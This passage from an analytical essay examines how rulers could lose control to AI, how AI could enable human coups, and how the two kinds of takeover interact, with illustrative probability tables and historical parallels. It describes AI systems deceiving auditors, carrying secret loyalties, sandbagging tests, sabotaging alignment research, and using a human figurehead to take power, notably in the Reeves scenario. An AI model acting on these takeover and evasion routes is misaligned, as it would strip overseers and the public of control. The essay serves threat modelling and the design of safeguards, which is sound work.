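Niu looked for signs of the mechanism in data from several countries between 2016 and 2024. Countries with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu interprets this to mean that efficient administrations deal with failures internally, before the public can see or dispute them. The same pattern would appear if efficient administrations had fewer failures. Niu describes the analysis as a plausibility test,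 and it does not measure whether any leader lost control.

### Warnings, second opinions and overrides

An operator-aligned system ought to warn its ruler about all this. In the third year it could tell the president that her officials should keep reading the original reports, and help her arrange that. But she would have to want such advice and act on it. One reply to Davidson points out that political leaders regularly appoint and listen to bad advisers. A ruler who dismisses people who bring bad news may also choose AI that withholds it.

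Davidson also makes the best case he can against his own view. AI companies might find that flattering systems sell better and stop offering systems that tell the truth about awkward subjects. Governments might prefer AI that justified their policies. Eventually even the people running the companies could believe their own marketing and have no truthful system to correct them. Davidson finds this coherent but unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever users can check it, which may make it truthful elsewhere, and because companies could keep honest systems for internal use.

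Part of the dispute is over what "aligned" means. Kulveit means AI that does what its developer wants and approves, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that is not terrible. The food system could meet that standard by doing excellent work and never mentioning the president's dependence. Davidson expects more from aligned AI, including truthful advice about where a policy is leading. He also thinks that delegating decisions to such AI could increase people's effective control, since it would pursue their aims more competently than they could. People would not be handing off control so long as they could still check the results and withdraw the authority. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats keeping control as a separate problem that people would face only after solving alignment.

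A cautious ruler could also buy AI from two suppliers, have each system check the other's work, and keep a small office of people to investigate disagreements. Hadshar points out that when one supplier is far ahead, its own systems may be the only ones capable of vetting its work. Niu proposes deliberately adding friction that auditors can inspect. Organisations would record what evidence the AI showed and what it left out, require a pause before important approvals, and give staff a set procedure for objecting.

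How much a ruler would lose by doing this depends heavily on the decision. If two weeks of human review delayed a land reform, hardly any rival would gain from it, but ten minutes might be far too long if missiles were on their way. So competition gives a government good reason to automate air defence completely and rather little reason to let AI decide everything else. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by getting round it. That seems right for air defence, but less so for the small office of investigators, which a rich state could afford almost indefinitely.

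Competition could favour rulers who keep control, since an army that ignores its commander is of little use to him. Kulveit and colleagues accept that governments will like AI officials because, if successfully controlled, they will not take bribes or build their own followings. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) doubts that authoritarian states can count on this. It argues that a state cannot punish an autonomous AI agent as it would a disloyal official, and that machine loyalty is only simulated. Automation would also leave the regime with more unemployed and resentful citizens. But a ruler does not need sincere loyalty if the systems reliably obey, and he can retrain or replace a disobedient system instead of punishing it, though he needs competent people or trustworthy AI to do the retraining.

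*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that states might do best to insist that their adversaries keep human control of weapons. Each side would then have a reason to keep its own commanders. The states would also have to verify the agreement, and Davidson describes how that might fail. One country's AI would need to inspect the training data and code of the other's AI, but the other country would not allow this if it could not trust the inspecting AI to keep secrets.

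### Whether the risk persists

Even a regime with good safeguards might have some chance each year of losing control to its AI. If that chance is *r* every year, the probability that human control lasts *n* years is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 1% a year, human control has about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years. At 5% a year, the chance is only about 8%.

The result changes if the risk falls fast enough. Suppose it starts at 5% and halves every year. The yearly risks then never add up to more than 10%, however long the regime lasts, so it has about a 90% chance of never losing control. The table compares several patterns, all invented for illustration.

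| Yearly chance of losing control | Still in control after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 90% | 60% | 37% |
| 5% every year | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 5% at first, halving every year | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% in year one, 5%/2 in year two, 5%/3 in year three, and so on | 86% | 80% | 77% |
| 1% at first, rising by one percentage point every year | 57% | under 0.1% | 0% |

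In the fourth row, the yearly risk keeps falling, but the regime is still certain to lose control eventually because the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. Its chance of survival would take more than 500,000 years to drop below 50%, so "eventually" can be a very weak claim. Anyone who says that AI would end up holding concentrated power within a century or so has to argue that the yearly risk stays substantial for decades.

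There are reasons to expect that it might. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes a scenario in which people try to keep control while AI outperforms them by a widening margin, so safeguards that worked for one generation of systems could fail for the next. A regime that loses its last human experts would face a rising risk, as in the bottom row. Individual rulers may also tolerate a risk that is bad for the regime in the long run. If the risk of losing control is 1% a year, a president has about an 82% chance of staying in control for 20 years, which she may consider good enough. Her successors then face the same choice with fewer human staff.

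Competition might ease, however, if a single power ruled the whole world. Hadshar notes that such a power would have no rivals to conquer or outperform it, and gives this as a reason a human tyranny could last. The lack of rivals would also remove much of the pressure to automate faster than people can check. The regime could accept slow human review, even of its weapons. Its ruler could still come to depend on AI out of convenience or misplaced trust.

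Davidson gives a more direct reason why the risk might fall. He thinks moderately misaligned AI may not last, since developers could set millions of very capable systems to work on alignment for years. Systems aligned well enough to make real progress would help build better-aligned successors, which would make further progress. If the systems were too misaligned to help, people would probably notice the lack of progress, unless the systems were deliberately sabotaging the work. He allows that a middling level of alignment might persist, perhaps because working out what people would want on reflection stays difficult as AI takes on more complex tasks.

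If he is right, a ruler might face a few dangerous years and then a long period of safety. But by the tenth year, the president in the example has no staff left who could tell a better-aligned system from one that only looked better aligned, so the improvement would have to come earlier, while people could still check it.

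## How human and AI seizures of power affect each other

A ruler who slowly comes to depend on AI has years to notice the problem, but someone who uses AI to seize a state has to trust it much sooner. The plotter must give the AI enough force to overcome a government, and cannot ask most people to check its loyalty because they would oppose the plot. These conditions would help a misaligned system take power, so a human takeover could turn into an AI takeover. A human takeover could also prevent an AI takeover if the new ruler stopped a reckless race to build stronger systems. Fear of an AI takeover might keep some people from plotting.

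### Three routes to a coup

Forethought describes three things that would make it easier for a few people to seize a state: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access to the best AI. Singular loyalty suits a head of state, who can openly ask for robot soldiers that obey the commander-in-chief. Today's military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for using it legally. If robots replaced the operators too, no human would be left to refuse an illegal order. Forethought imagines an army that rushes to buy such robots because of a threat from a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so the robots sometimes obey him even when he breaks the law.

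Davidson told AXRP that a president who takes this route runs no risk of getting caught, because he acts openly and claims a legitimate reason for each step. Davidson thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military. But it has no provision for a robot army, and he is not confident that its text would prohibit one that is loyal to the president.

The head of an AI company has no legal authority to command an army, so he would need AI that is secretly loyal to him. Building in that loyalty today would take a lot of technical work by people who might notice or object. Once AI does the company's research, he could order it to do this work instead. Auditors might miss the loyalty because their own AI is weaker or because the company withholds its training data. He would still have to destroy the evidence. Davidson points out that if a copy of the model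 survived, someone might invent a better test five years later and expose him.

Exclusive access could come from concentration across AI projects and within them. Rising costs, faster progress or a government merger could leave only one or two leading projects. Inside each project, executives could restrict the most dangerous capabilities to themselves and replace the researchers who used to need them. They could also hide these capabilities by ordering a model to do badly in tests. Forethought's April 2025 report found no requirement for companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. A small group with exclusive access could hack the army's robots or build its own. Davidson thinks the most obvious use of this access would be to ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the government and the army.

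All three would remove people who might have stopped the plotter, most of whom might also have stopped a misaligned AI system. For example, a soldier who refuses to fire on parliament can refuse whether the order came from a general or from an AI system the general uses.

### Where Reeves could lose control

Forethought combines the three in an invented scenario. In 2030, the US government merges its most advanced AI development into one programme, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. When he begins to fear that Pentagon officials will weaponise the technology, an AI adviser that only he can use proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The AI workforce builds this loyalty into each new generation, and outside testers cannot detect it because the project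 is so far ahead of everyone else. The army then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that will obey Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

In the scenario, the AI is loyal to Reeves. A misaligned system could act in almost the same way but keep the power for itself. Its first opportunity would come when Reeves dismissed his researchers, who might have noticed strange results or warned one another about them. With them gone, Reeves would get nearly all his information about the AI from the AI itself.

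The adviser also proposed the plan. A misaligned adviser would have good reason to do so, because the plan puts the adviser's work inside the army and gives Reeves a motive to keep auditors away. Such an adviser might also exaggerate the threat from the Pentagon. Reeves cannot ask another expert whether the advice is sound without revealing that he is considering treason.

Reeves then has to find out whether the hidden loyalty is to him or to the systems that wrote it. He could give a secret order in a simulation and see whether the drones obey, but they might obey in either case. Ordering the AI to help build a replacement with different goals would be a better test, since a misaligned system would lose something by complying. Even then, he would need someone else to confirm that the replacement's goals were different.

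The misaligned system still has reason to obey Reeves at the White House, because he is about to remove the president, one of the few people who could lawfully shut the project down. The system can wait to disobey until Reeves gives an order that conflicts with its goals. By then, he cannot turn to the courts or the old military command for help, because he has overthrown the government they served.

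Reeves could have protected himself from his AI by keeping a few researchers in the plot, having a separately developed system check it, or fitting the robots with an off-switch that did not depend on their AI. But any of the researchers might betray him, the separate system would probably have to come from people he does not control, and others might find the off-switch and use it to stop the coup. Because these precautions would make him more vulnerable to other people, a plotter has a reason to take fewer of them than a lawful government would.

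### Whether the danger would deter plotters

Reeves, like Davidson's president with a robot army, only has to believe that his AI is loyal. The coup could go ahead even if nobody had solved alignment, and Davidson told AXRP that such a president would be "laying the groundwork for AI takeover". Better alignment research would then affect how long the coup leader stayed in power more than whether he gained it. Davidson's one exception is that fewer people would attempt a coup if everyone knew that alignment was unsolved, so a widely known solution could encourage coups.

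Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, hoped that people plotting to seize power with AI would come to fear the AI themselves. To give an AI a secret loyalty, a company must show that the AI can hide its aims and still pass tests. A misaligned AI would do the same to deceive the company. An executive who succeeded should therefore worry that the AI was deceiving him too, and that it would use any power he gave it for its own aims.

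Davidson was not convinced, because the executive would learn that an AI could deceive people but might still have strong evidence that it was not deceiving him. His company could have better tests than the outside auditors, and could train the model to pass the auditors' tests without teaching it to pass the company's own.

Filan replied that the executive already has a comfortable life, so he would need to be very confident that the AI has no hidden aims of its own. Even a 5% chance of such aims would mean the same chance of hastening disaster. Davidson answered that companies might accept a risk of this size anyway when they release a model, so if an executive has already decided to deploy the AI, making it loyal to him may not add much to the danger.

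The disagreement depends on what would happen if the executive did not plot. In an illustrative case, ruling the country is worth 1 to him, his present life is worth 0.97, losing everything to a misaligned AI is worth 0, and the coup cannot fail for other reasons. If he could avoid the AI risk by not plotting, he should not plot, because staying put would be worth 0.97 and a coup with a 5% risk would be worth 0.95. But if his company will deploy the AI widely anyway, with the same 5% risk, staying put is worth only 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.92. He would then prefer a coup even if it raised the risk to 6%, because it would be worth 0.94.

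Filan suggested that people plotting a coup would also deploy their AI more widely, giving it more opportunity to gain power. Davidson thought this was a good point that he had not considered. A company planning a coup would probably have to get its AI into the military faster than its rivals, because controlling only half of the army's systems might not be enough. Worry about misalignment could discourage this. But Davidson expects companies to deploy AI very widely without worrying much, and Filan agreed that deploying 20% more would probably not change the outcome.

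Fear of misaligned AI probably offers some protection against seizures of power, mostly by deterring careful people. It does less to deter someone who is overconfident or expects to lose everything if he does nothing. Reeves acts because he fears what the Pentagon will do. A leader who expects a rival to stage a coup might similarly decide that waiting is more dangerous than trusting an AI he has not finished testing.

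### What a successful coup would reveal

If an AI carries out a coup for someone and the coup goes as planned, that might be good evidence that alignment works. The AI was capable of taking over a country, and it handed power to the person who gave the order. An AI seeking power for itself would have had an excellent opportunity to keep it. On this argument, the chance of a later AI takeover would be much lower after the coup than before it. The coup might also end the race between companies within that country.

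If AI hands power to a human only when alignment is going well, most successful human takeovers would happen in cases where AI was unlikely to take over anyway. They would therefore mainly replace futures in which nobody seized power, and would seldom save the world from misaligned AI.

One reply is that a misaligned system might still need the ruler. If people were useful to it in taking over the United States, they might remain useful while it gathered power elsewhere. The international race would also continue, which could lead a new dictator to deploy later systems recklessly. And a country where a coup had become possible would probably have neglected obvious precautions that nearly everyone had reason to want, such as good computer security and checks for hidden aims. This would suggest that developers had neglected alignment too.

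The international AI race might not last long if AI was already good enough to overthrow a major government. A country with a large lead could soon stop its rivals, and a leader who had seized power at home might well be willing to do so. But if the race was close, it would continue after the coup.

The coup is much less reassuring if a misaligned system would wait to reveal itself, and such a system could have practical reasons to wait. Explaining conventional coups on the AXRP podcast, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds by convincing soldiers that everyone else will accept the new leadership. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side, so a small force can win if the others expect it to. People know what it means to accept a new president, but they might resist an AI that announced it was in charge, and foreign governments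 might attack it. With a human figurehead, the AI could get a good deal of cooperation without extra effort.

### Whether a figurehead counts as human rule

Suppose a misaligned AI system is certain to end up in control and is using a human ruler only because he is convenient for dealing with other countries. The ruler believes he is in charge. People can call this an AI takeover, since the AI will decide what happens, or a human takeover followed by an AI takeover.

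Estimates of how long a human takeover would last depend on how forecasters classify a figurehead, a person who rules in name while an AI holds the power. If they count this as AI rule, human takeovers include only cases in which the AI was loyal, so a later AI takeover is unlikely. If they count the figurehead as a human ruler, a human takeover may well be temporary. The chance that AI ends up in control is the same either way, so two forecasters can appear to disagree about how often people would keep power after a coup when they only disagree about whether to count figureheads as human rulers.

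The replacement test is more useful because it depends on what the ruler could still do. If Reeves could switch the system off and govern without it for a few months, he holds power, even if he is likely to lose it later. But if the system controls the off-switch and everyone who could repair it, the system already has control, even if it never disobeys him. On this test the hand-off happens at a definite point, although Reeves may not be able to tell when he has passed it.

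### An illustrative model

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the two kinds of takeover can depend on each other. People attempt to seize power in 20% of cases. If the AI is misaligned, it ends up in control in 30% of the cases without an attempt and 80% of the cases with one, because the plotters have armed it and removed the people who might have stopped it. If the AI is loyal to whoever controls it, it never takes power for itself, and half of the human attempts succeed.

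A misaligned AI therefore ends up in control in 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% of cases. If the AI has a 25% chance of being misaligned, the overall chance of an AI ending up in control is 10%. People end up in control only if the AI is loyal and they try to seize power and succeed. The chance of this is 75% × 20% × 50% = 7.5%. The table shows the results for other chances of misalignment.

| Chance that the AI is misaligned | AI ends up in control | Humans end up in control | Neither |
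|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| 25% | 10% | 7.5% | 82.5% |
| 20% | 8% | 8% | 84% |
| 10% | 4% | 9% | 87% |
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

At 20%, AI and people are equally likely to end up holding the power. Above 20%, AI is more likely to, even though only people openly attempt coups.

If the chance of misalignment is 25%, preventing half of coup attempts reduces the chance of human control from 7.5% to 3.75% and the chance of AI control from 10% to 8.75%. AI control falls by less because most AI takeovers in the model do not need a human plot. It falls at all only because the model assumes that plotters make takeover easier for a misaligned system. If a misaligned system succeeded in 30% of cases with or without plotters, preventing coups would not affect the chance of AI takeover.

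In the model, a successful coup is reassuring overall only if fewer than about five in eight misaligned systems would keep their ruler as a figurehead at first. With a 25% chance of misalignment, a loyal AI succeeds in 7.5% of all cases, and a misaligned AI ends up in control in 4%. If every misaligned system kept its ruler as a figurehead at first, these outcomes would look the same from outside. An observer would see a successful coup in 11.5% of cases, and the AI would be misaligned in about 35% of them, so the coup should make the observer more worried than before. If every misaligned system revealed itself immediately, a ruler who was still giving orders a week later could be sure that his AI was loyal.

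The model leaves out any benefit of a coup. A new ruler with loyal AI might stop the race and prevent a later, misaligned generation of AI from taking over. Preventing half of the coup attempts would also prevent half of the successful coups, and the race would continue in those cases. This would cause more AI takeovers than it prevented only if the later generation would take over in more than a third of the cases where no coup stopped it. The new ruler would also have to remove that danger completely, even though he would still rely on AI to stay in power.

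### Better alignment and easier misuse

The table suggests that as AI becomes less likely to be misaligned, AI takeovers become rarer but human takeovers become more common. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine this trade-off in *Misalignment or misuse?* for AGI, by which they mean AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people. They argue that a would-be dictator needs AI that will follow a long plan to the end, which a system that ignores him or changes course will not do.

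They find some support for this in how developers train AI now. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the ones people prefer. In representation engineering, developers change the patterns inside the model that correspond to traits such as honesty or anger. Someone could use the first method to reward a model for helping with a coup, or the second to make it more dishonest. Anthropic developed constitutional AI, in which an AI supplies much of the feedback, and its researchers acknowledged that this could make it easier to train harmful systems.

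It matters whose wishes the AI serves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that if the AI gave proper weight to the interests of everyone who matters morally, there would in principle be nobody left to exploit. But the people who control a model can usually retrain it, and today a small amount of further training is often enough to undo its safety training. A model that starts out serving the public might therefore stop doing so under a new owner.

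They also distinguish *static* alignment, in which an AI shares a person's goals as they are now, from *dynamic* alignment, in which it keeps up when those goals change. Reeves might train his systems to defend the country under the "more rational governance structure" he promises when he takes power. If he later grew tired of ruling and wanted elections again, statically aligned systems might stop him. They would be carrying out his old orders, but he could no longer overrule them. Dynamic alignment would protect him from this, but it would also make him a much more capable tyrant.

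An AI system could be aligned well enough that it would neither seize power itself nor help people carry out a coup. A very capable system that firmly intended to resist misuse would probably succeed most of the time. But developers also want systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that they accept correction from people, so that developers can fix mistakes. Anyone who takes control of a corrigible system can give it bad goals. A system that no one can redirect avoids this problem but may keep any bad goals it already has.

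Despite the trade-off, better alignment still lowers the total chance of a takeover in the model. Reducing the chance of misalignment from 25% to 10% cuts the total from 17.5% to 13%, because AI takeovers fall by more than human ones rise. The result would change if success at alignment encouraged plotters, as Davidson suggested it might. If attempts doubled to 40% of cases, people would end up in control in 18% of cases and AI in 5%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter necessarily speculative, since they consider only a few current techniques and developers may later use quite different ones.

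### Shared causes and shared precautions

Competition could make both human and AI takeovers more likely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country racing to build superintelligence might lose the race, start a war, or lose control of the AI. International relations scholars usually describe the world as an anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive lead in AI could become that authority, but if the AI escaped its control, the AI could become that authority instead.

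Racing also discourages the checks that would reveal a plot. An army that expects to fall behind may deploy robots before anyone has decided whose orders they should refuse, and its suppliers may spend less time testing whether the robots would obey anyone. Rendall and colleagues do not think China yet appears determined to race to superintelligence, and if they are right, the United States could help create the race it fears.

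Secrecy inside AI companies is another cause of both kinds of seizure. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. If AI speeds up AI research, those months could amount to an enormous lead. During that time, an executive could build a secret loyalty into a model, or a misaligned model could change its successors. People outside the company would not know that such a capable model existed, and could not test it until the damage was done.

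Many of the same precautions should therefore help against both dangers. Forethought recommends *alignment audits*, in which auditors with full access to a model and its training data look for hidden objectives. Researchers have already built simple models with hidden objectives that auditors can practise on. Auditors don't need to know in advance whether a suspicious objective came from an executive or from a mistake in training. Forethought also suggests having several people review all the code for a new model and putting different teams in charge of different stages of its development. Reeves would then have needed accomplices, and a misaligned AI would have had to deceive several groups.

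Another suggestion is to take a digital fingerprint of a model as soon as its training ends, by calculating a short code from the numbers that make up the model. Any later change to the model would change the code, which would reveal tampering by a person or an AI, but not a hidden loyalty that the model acquired during training.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other "uniform improvements". These include slowing the most dangerous kinds of development, independent risk assessments before release, and clearer legal liability for harm. They think such social measures help with both risks more often than narrow technical work does, but expect them to be more effective against misuse than against a sudden AI takeover. The law may not be able to restrain a powerful enough system that aims to disempower people, whereas a human plotter still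 needs access and resources and has to get past the people watching him.

A government could also abuse coup prevention. A president who warned that an AI company was planning a coup might replace its leaders with his own supporters and develop AI faster to keep ahead of other suspected plotters. These measures would make his own coup easier without making the AI any safer. Forethought proposes spreading oversight among the legislature, all the major parties and independent experts, so that no single leader can decide what counts as a threat.

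Other measures may reduce the risk that people seize power but increase the risk that AI systems do. For example, if companies publish powerful models for anyone to download, a small group is less likely to have the exclusive access that would make a coup easier, and independent researchers can study alignment more easily. But more people can misuse the models, and nobody can supervise every copy to ensure that it stays aligned.

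### Which takeover would be worse

When measures conflict in this way, the choice between them depends partly on how bad each kind of takeover would be. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse, although he presents the argument as a rough note. Many people who worry about AI assume instead that a human dictator would be less bad.

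Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel when they could get away with it, and that ordinary life sometimes still does. Developers, by contrast, try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can watch it far more closely than parents can watch a child. He therefore expects an average AI to meet human moral standards better than an average person. People who seize power are also unlikely to be average, and may be unusually vain, ruthless or manipulative. Some people enjoy cruelty or want revenge, which he thinks is less likely in AI. He also expects AI to be more competent and so make fewer disastrous mistakes, although a human ruler who took its advice could avoid them too.

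He sees serious problems with this. An AI that seizes power is not average either, and the seizure would suggest that its training had failed. Training might have failed to make it obedient while still giving it decent values, but nobody could count on that. AI values are also harder to predict than human ones. Future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward them for finishing work efficiently and seldom for being kind. If such a system took over, it might fill the future with well-organised projects of no value to anyone. A human ruler might behave better once he was secure and had all the wealth he wanted.

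Another argument that AI takeover would be worse starts from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's observation that people can flourish only under very specific conditions, so most goals an AI might have by accident would be bad for us. They compare misaligned AI to superintelligent aliens about to arrive on Earth with unknown intentions. The aliens might be peaceful, but relying on that would be foolish. Even a dictator who treats people terribly needs breathable air and probably wants some of them alive, so he is unlikely to destroy the planet through indifference.

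This seems a good reason to fear extinction more from AI than from a dictator, but a weaker reason to prefer the dictator in every other respect. AI could let him stay in power indefinitely, so people could not just wait for him to die. The comparison also assumes that he would be in control. If a coup made him only a figurehead, an AI that nobody could correct would hold the real power, and people would still have a ruler nobody chose.

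Some people conclude that a human takeover could even be desirable, but their argument assumes that it would always prevent an AI takeover. Under that assumption, if a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the value of the future and an AI takeover would destroy nearly all of it, a human takeover would be better than facing an AI takeover risk of more than 10%. In the model, AI ends up in control in 10% of all cases, but human coups succeed only in cases where the AI is loyal and would not have taken over anyway. A coup could therefore prevent an AI takeover only if a later generation of AI would otherwise have been misaligned.

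### A single central project

A single national AI project could make AI safer but a coup easier. Forethought accepts that the project might end competition between companies, allow more spending on safety, and make it harder for foreign spies to steal a model or for the model to escape. But it would be the single point of failure that Davidson warns about, and if it inspected its own AI, the inspecting systems might have the same secret loyalty as the ones they inspected.

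In the model, suppose that a central project reduces the chance of misalignment from 25% to 15% but raises the success rate of human coups with loyal AI from 50% to 80%. AI would then end up in control in 6% of cases instead of 10%, and people in 13.6% instead of 7.5%. The total chance of a takeover rises, so someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad should oppose the project, but someone who thought a human takeover less than about two-thirds as bad as an AI takeover should support it.

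This assumes that centralisation gives a misaligned system no extra help. But if all the army's equipment came from one project's AI, the system might find it easier to take over without any human plot. If its chance of doing so rose from 30% to 50%, AI would end up in control in 8.4% of cases, and the project would be worthwhile only if a human takeover was less than about a quarter as bad as an AI takeover. Forethought recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government goes ahead anyway, Forethought recommends that the legislature, the courts and ideally allied countries oversee the project, and that several organisations sell access to its systems. Competent outsiders would then have been using the same AI as Reeves, and some might have asked it what he was planning.

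## Historical cases of guards and ministers displacing rulers

For thousands of years, rulers have armed servants they could not fully control, and some of those servants ended up ruling in their place. In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari uses this record to argue that dictators would be especially easy for AI to displace. In a passage that Newwz Space reprints, he says dictators are probably "the weakest spot" in humanity's defences against AI. He thinks an AI could seize power most easily by winning the favour of "some paranoid Tiberius", a reference to the Roman emperor who relied on the commander of his bodyguard.

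### Harari's argument

In an interview with Nathan Gardels, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari points out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. A dictator who relies on AI gains a new and very capable subordinate that could do the same.

He also thinks an AI would need to manipulate only one person in a dictatorship. If it learned to manipulate an American president, he says in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, it might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press.

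A summary of the book on Pedro Doria's wiki describes a thought experiment in which a security algorithm wakes a dictator to warn him that his defence minister is about to stage a coup. He may die if he ignores a true warning, but acting on it lets the algorithm decide who threatens him. If he thinks losing his life would be twenty times as bad as losing a minister, he should arrest the minister even if the warning has only a 10% chance of being true. An algorithm that exploited this reasoning could remove almost anyone, including the people who might have told him that its warnings were false.

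A dictator could set up an office to check the algorithm, but an office with enough expertise and authority to do that could also constrain him. Harari calls this the dictator's dilemma. Elsewhere, Harari says that the only thing missing for a takeover by an algorithm is enough trust in it among the people at the top.

According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus*, Harari offers this as a warning, not a prediction. In *The Doom Nexus*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2025) dismisses the book's alarm about AI as the product of shallow scholarship. Harari's argument assumes that suspicious people are easy to manipulate. A suspicious ruler may believe a false warning about his minister, but he may also come to suspect whoever gave it, and Tiberius did both.

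### Tiberius and Sejanus

Sejanus commanded the Praetorian Guard, the bodyguard of the emperor Tiberius and the strongest armed force in Rome. In about AD 23 he brought its scattered units together in one camp at the edge of the city. Tiberius had good reason to trust him. According to the Roman historian Tacitus, Sejanus shielded the emperor with his body when the roof of a cave fell in on a dinner party in AD 26.

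Tiberius left Rome that year, soon settled on the island of Capri and never entered the city again. Tacitus writes that Sejanus had encouraged the move, which would let him control who saw the emperor and handle most of the emperor's letters, since soldiers carried them. Sejanus warned Tiberius about relatives who stood to inherit the throne, and Sejanus's allies prosecuted those relatives' friends. By AD 30 Tiberius had banished Agrippina, the widow of his adopted son, along with her eldest son, and had imprisoned her second son.

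In AD 31 Tiberius turned against Sejanus. The historian Josephus says that Antonia, the emperor's sister-in-law, warned Tiberius, who was on Capri, through a trusted slave. Tiberius secretly gave command of the Guard to an officer, Macro, and sent him to Rome with a letter for the Senate. Macro told Sejanus that the letter would grant him new powers. When Sejanus went in to hear it, Macro showed the guardsmen outside his commission, promised them a bonus and sent them back to their camp, and men from the city watch took their place. The long, rambling letter ended by ordering Sejanus's arrest, and he was dead by the end of the day.

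In the best-known example of a captured emperor, Sejanus controlled much of what Tiberius knew, but Tiberius could still replace him. To do so, Tiberius needed a message that reached him by another route, a competent successor to Sejanus, and soldiers who would take his money over their commander's orders. If Antonia's letter had passed through Sejanus's office, Tiberius might not have removed him. A ruler whose AI sorts all his messages, and who has no other system able to run his army, would lack most of what saved Tiberius.

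Tiberius still depended on the Guard under its new commander, Macro. He died in AD 37, and Tacitus reports that Macro had him smothered. That story may be false, and so may some of the details about Sejanus, since no historian whose work survives had much reason to defend him.

### Frankish kings, an Egyptian sultan and Japanese emperors

The Merovingian kings, who ruled the Franks in what is now France and western Germany, depended on an official called the mayor of the palace. The mayor at first ran the royal household and later handed out land and led armies. Several kings inherited the throne as children, and nobles got used to asking the mayor for favours instead of the king. One family made the office hereditary, and in 687 it defeated its main rivals in battle. After that a king could hardly dismiss the mayor, because the mayor's family had more land and soldiers than he did.

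The family still waited 64 years to take the crown. An earlier mayor had put his own son on the throne and been killed for it. In 751 Pippin the Short obtained the pope's approval, deposed Childeric III and sent him to a monastery. Einhard, a courtier of Pippin's son Charlemagne, wrote the best-known description of these last kings, in which they receive ambassadors and repeat answers the mayor had taught them. He had an obvious reason to make the old dynasty look useless.

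In Egypt, slave soldiers took power from the ruling dynasty within months of a sultan's death. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub distrusted many of his troops, so he bought young Turkic slaves and had them trained as soldiers, known as Mamluks, who owed their careers to him personally. He died in 1249 while a French crusading army was advancing on Cairo, and the Mamluks played a large part in defeating it. His son Turanshah then began giving important posts to his own followers, and in May 1250 the Mamluks killed him. They didn't need to control what he knew, because he had no other force strong enough to stop them. Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517.

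The soldiers al-Salih had bought served him quite well, but their loyalty did not pass to his heir. A ruler who has AI trained to obey him personally would likewise have to arrange, before he died, for its obedience to pass to his heir, and the heir would have to trust that arrangement.

Japanese emperors lost power but kept their titles. The court in Kyoto relied on provincial warriors to keep order and protect the estates that supplied its income. In 1192 it gave the strongest of them, Minamoto no Yoritomo, the title of shogun, or supreme military commander. The emperors knew they had lost power but had no army of their own to recover it. A retired emperor tried in 1221 and died in exile. Emperor Go-Daigo succeeded in 1333 with the help of warriors who had changed sides, but three years later one of them drove him out and founded a new line of shoguns.

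The shoguns could lose power in the same way. For much of the thirteenth century, the Hōjō family of regents governed on behalf of shoguns who were sometimes small children. Japan then had an emperor who reigned, a shogun who formally commanded the warriors, and a regent who made the decisions. Military rule lasted, with interruptions, for nearly seven centuries. The emperor's title was still useful in 1868, when opponents of the last shogun ended that rule by overthrowing him in the emperor's name.

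These cases show that a servant can displace a ruler by several routes, but not how often it happens. Historians pay more attention to the guards who took over, but many others served loyally. Hundreds of Louis XVI's Swiss Guards died in 1792 after defending his palace. Estimating the danger would require a sample of guards and ministers chosen without regard to whether they betrayed their rulers.

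### How modern dictators lost office

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He could establish what had happened to 303 of them.

| How the leader lost office | Number | Share of the 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
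| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik uses "coup" for any removal of a dictator by insiders, meaning members of his inner circle, government or security forces, even if the army took no part. Insiders remain the most common cause of removal when Svolik leaves out leaders who lasted less than a year.

The 68% figure covers only forced exits. It excludes dictators who died naturally in office or left through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession, so it does not mean that insiders removed two-thirds of all dictators. Other datasets use different definitions, and their totals differ a good deal. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a thesis on irregular changes of leader, reports that coups made up more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015 in one dataset, while another records 245 removals by coup between 1950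 and 2024. Coups are a leading cause of forced or irregular exits in both of the datasets that compare causes.

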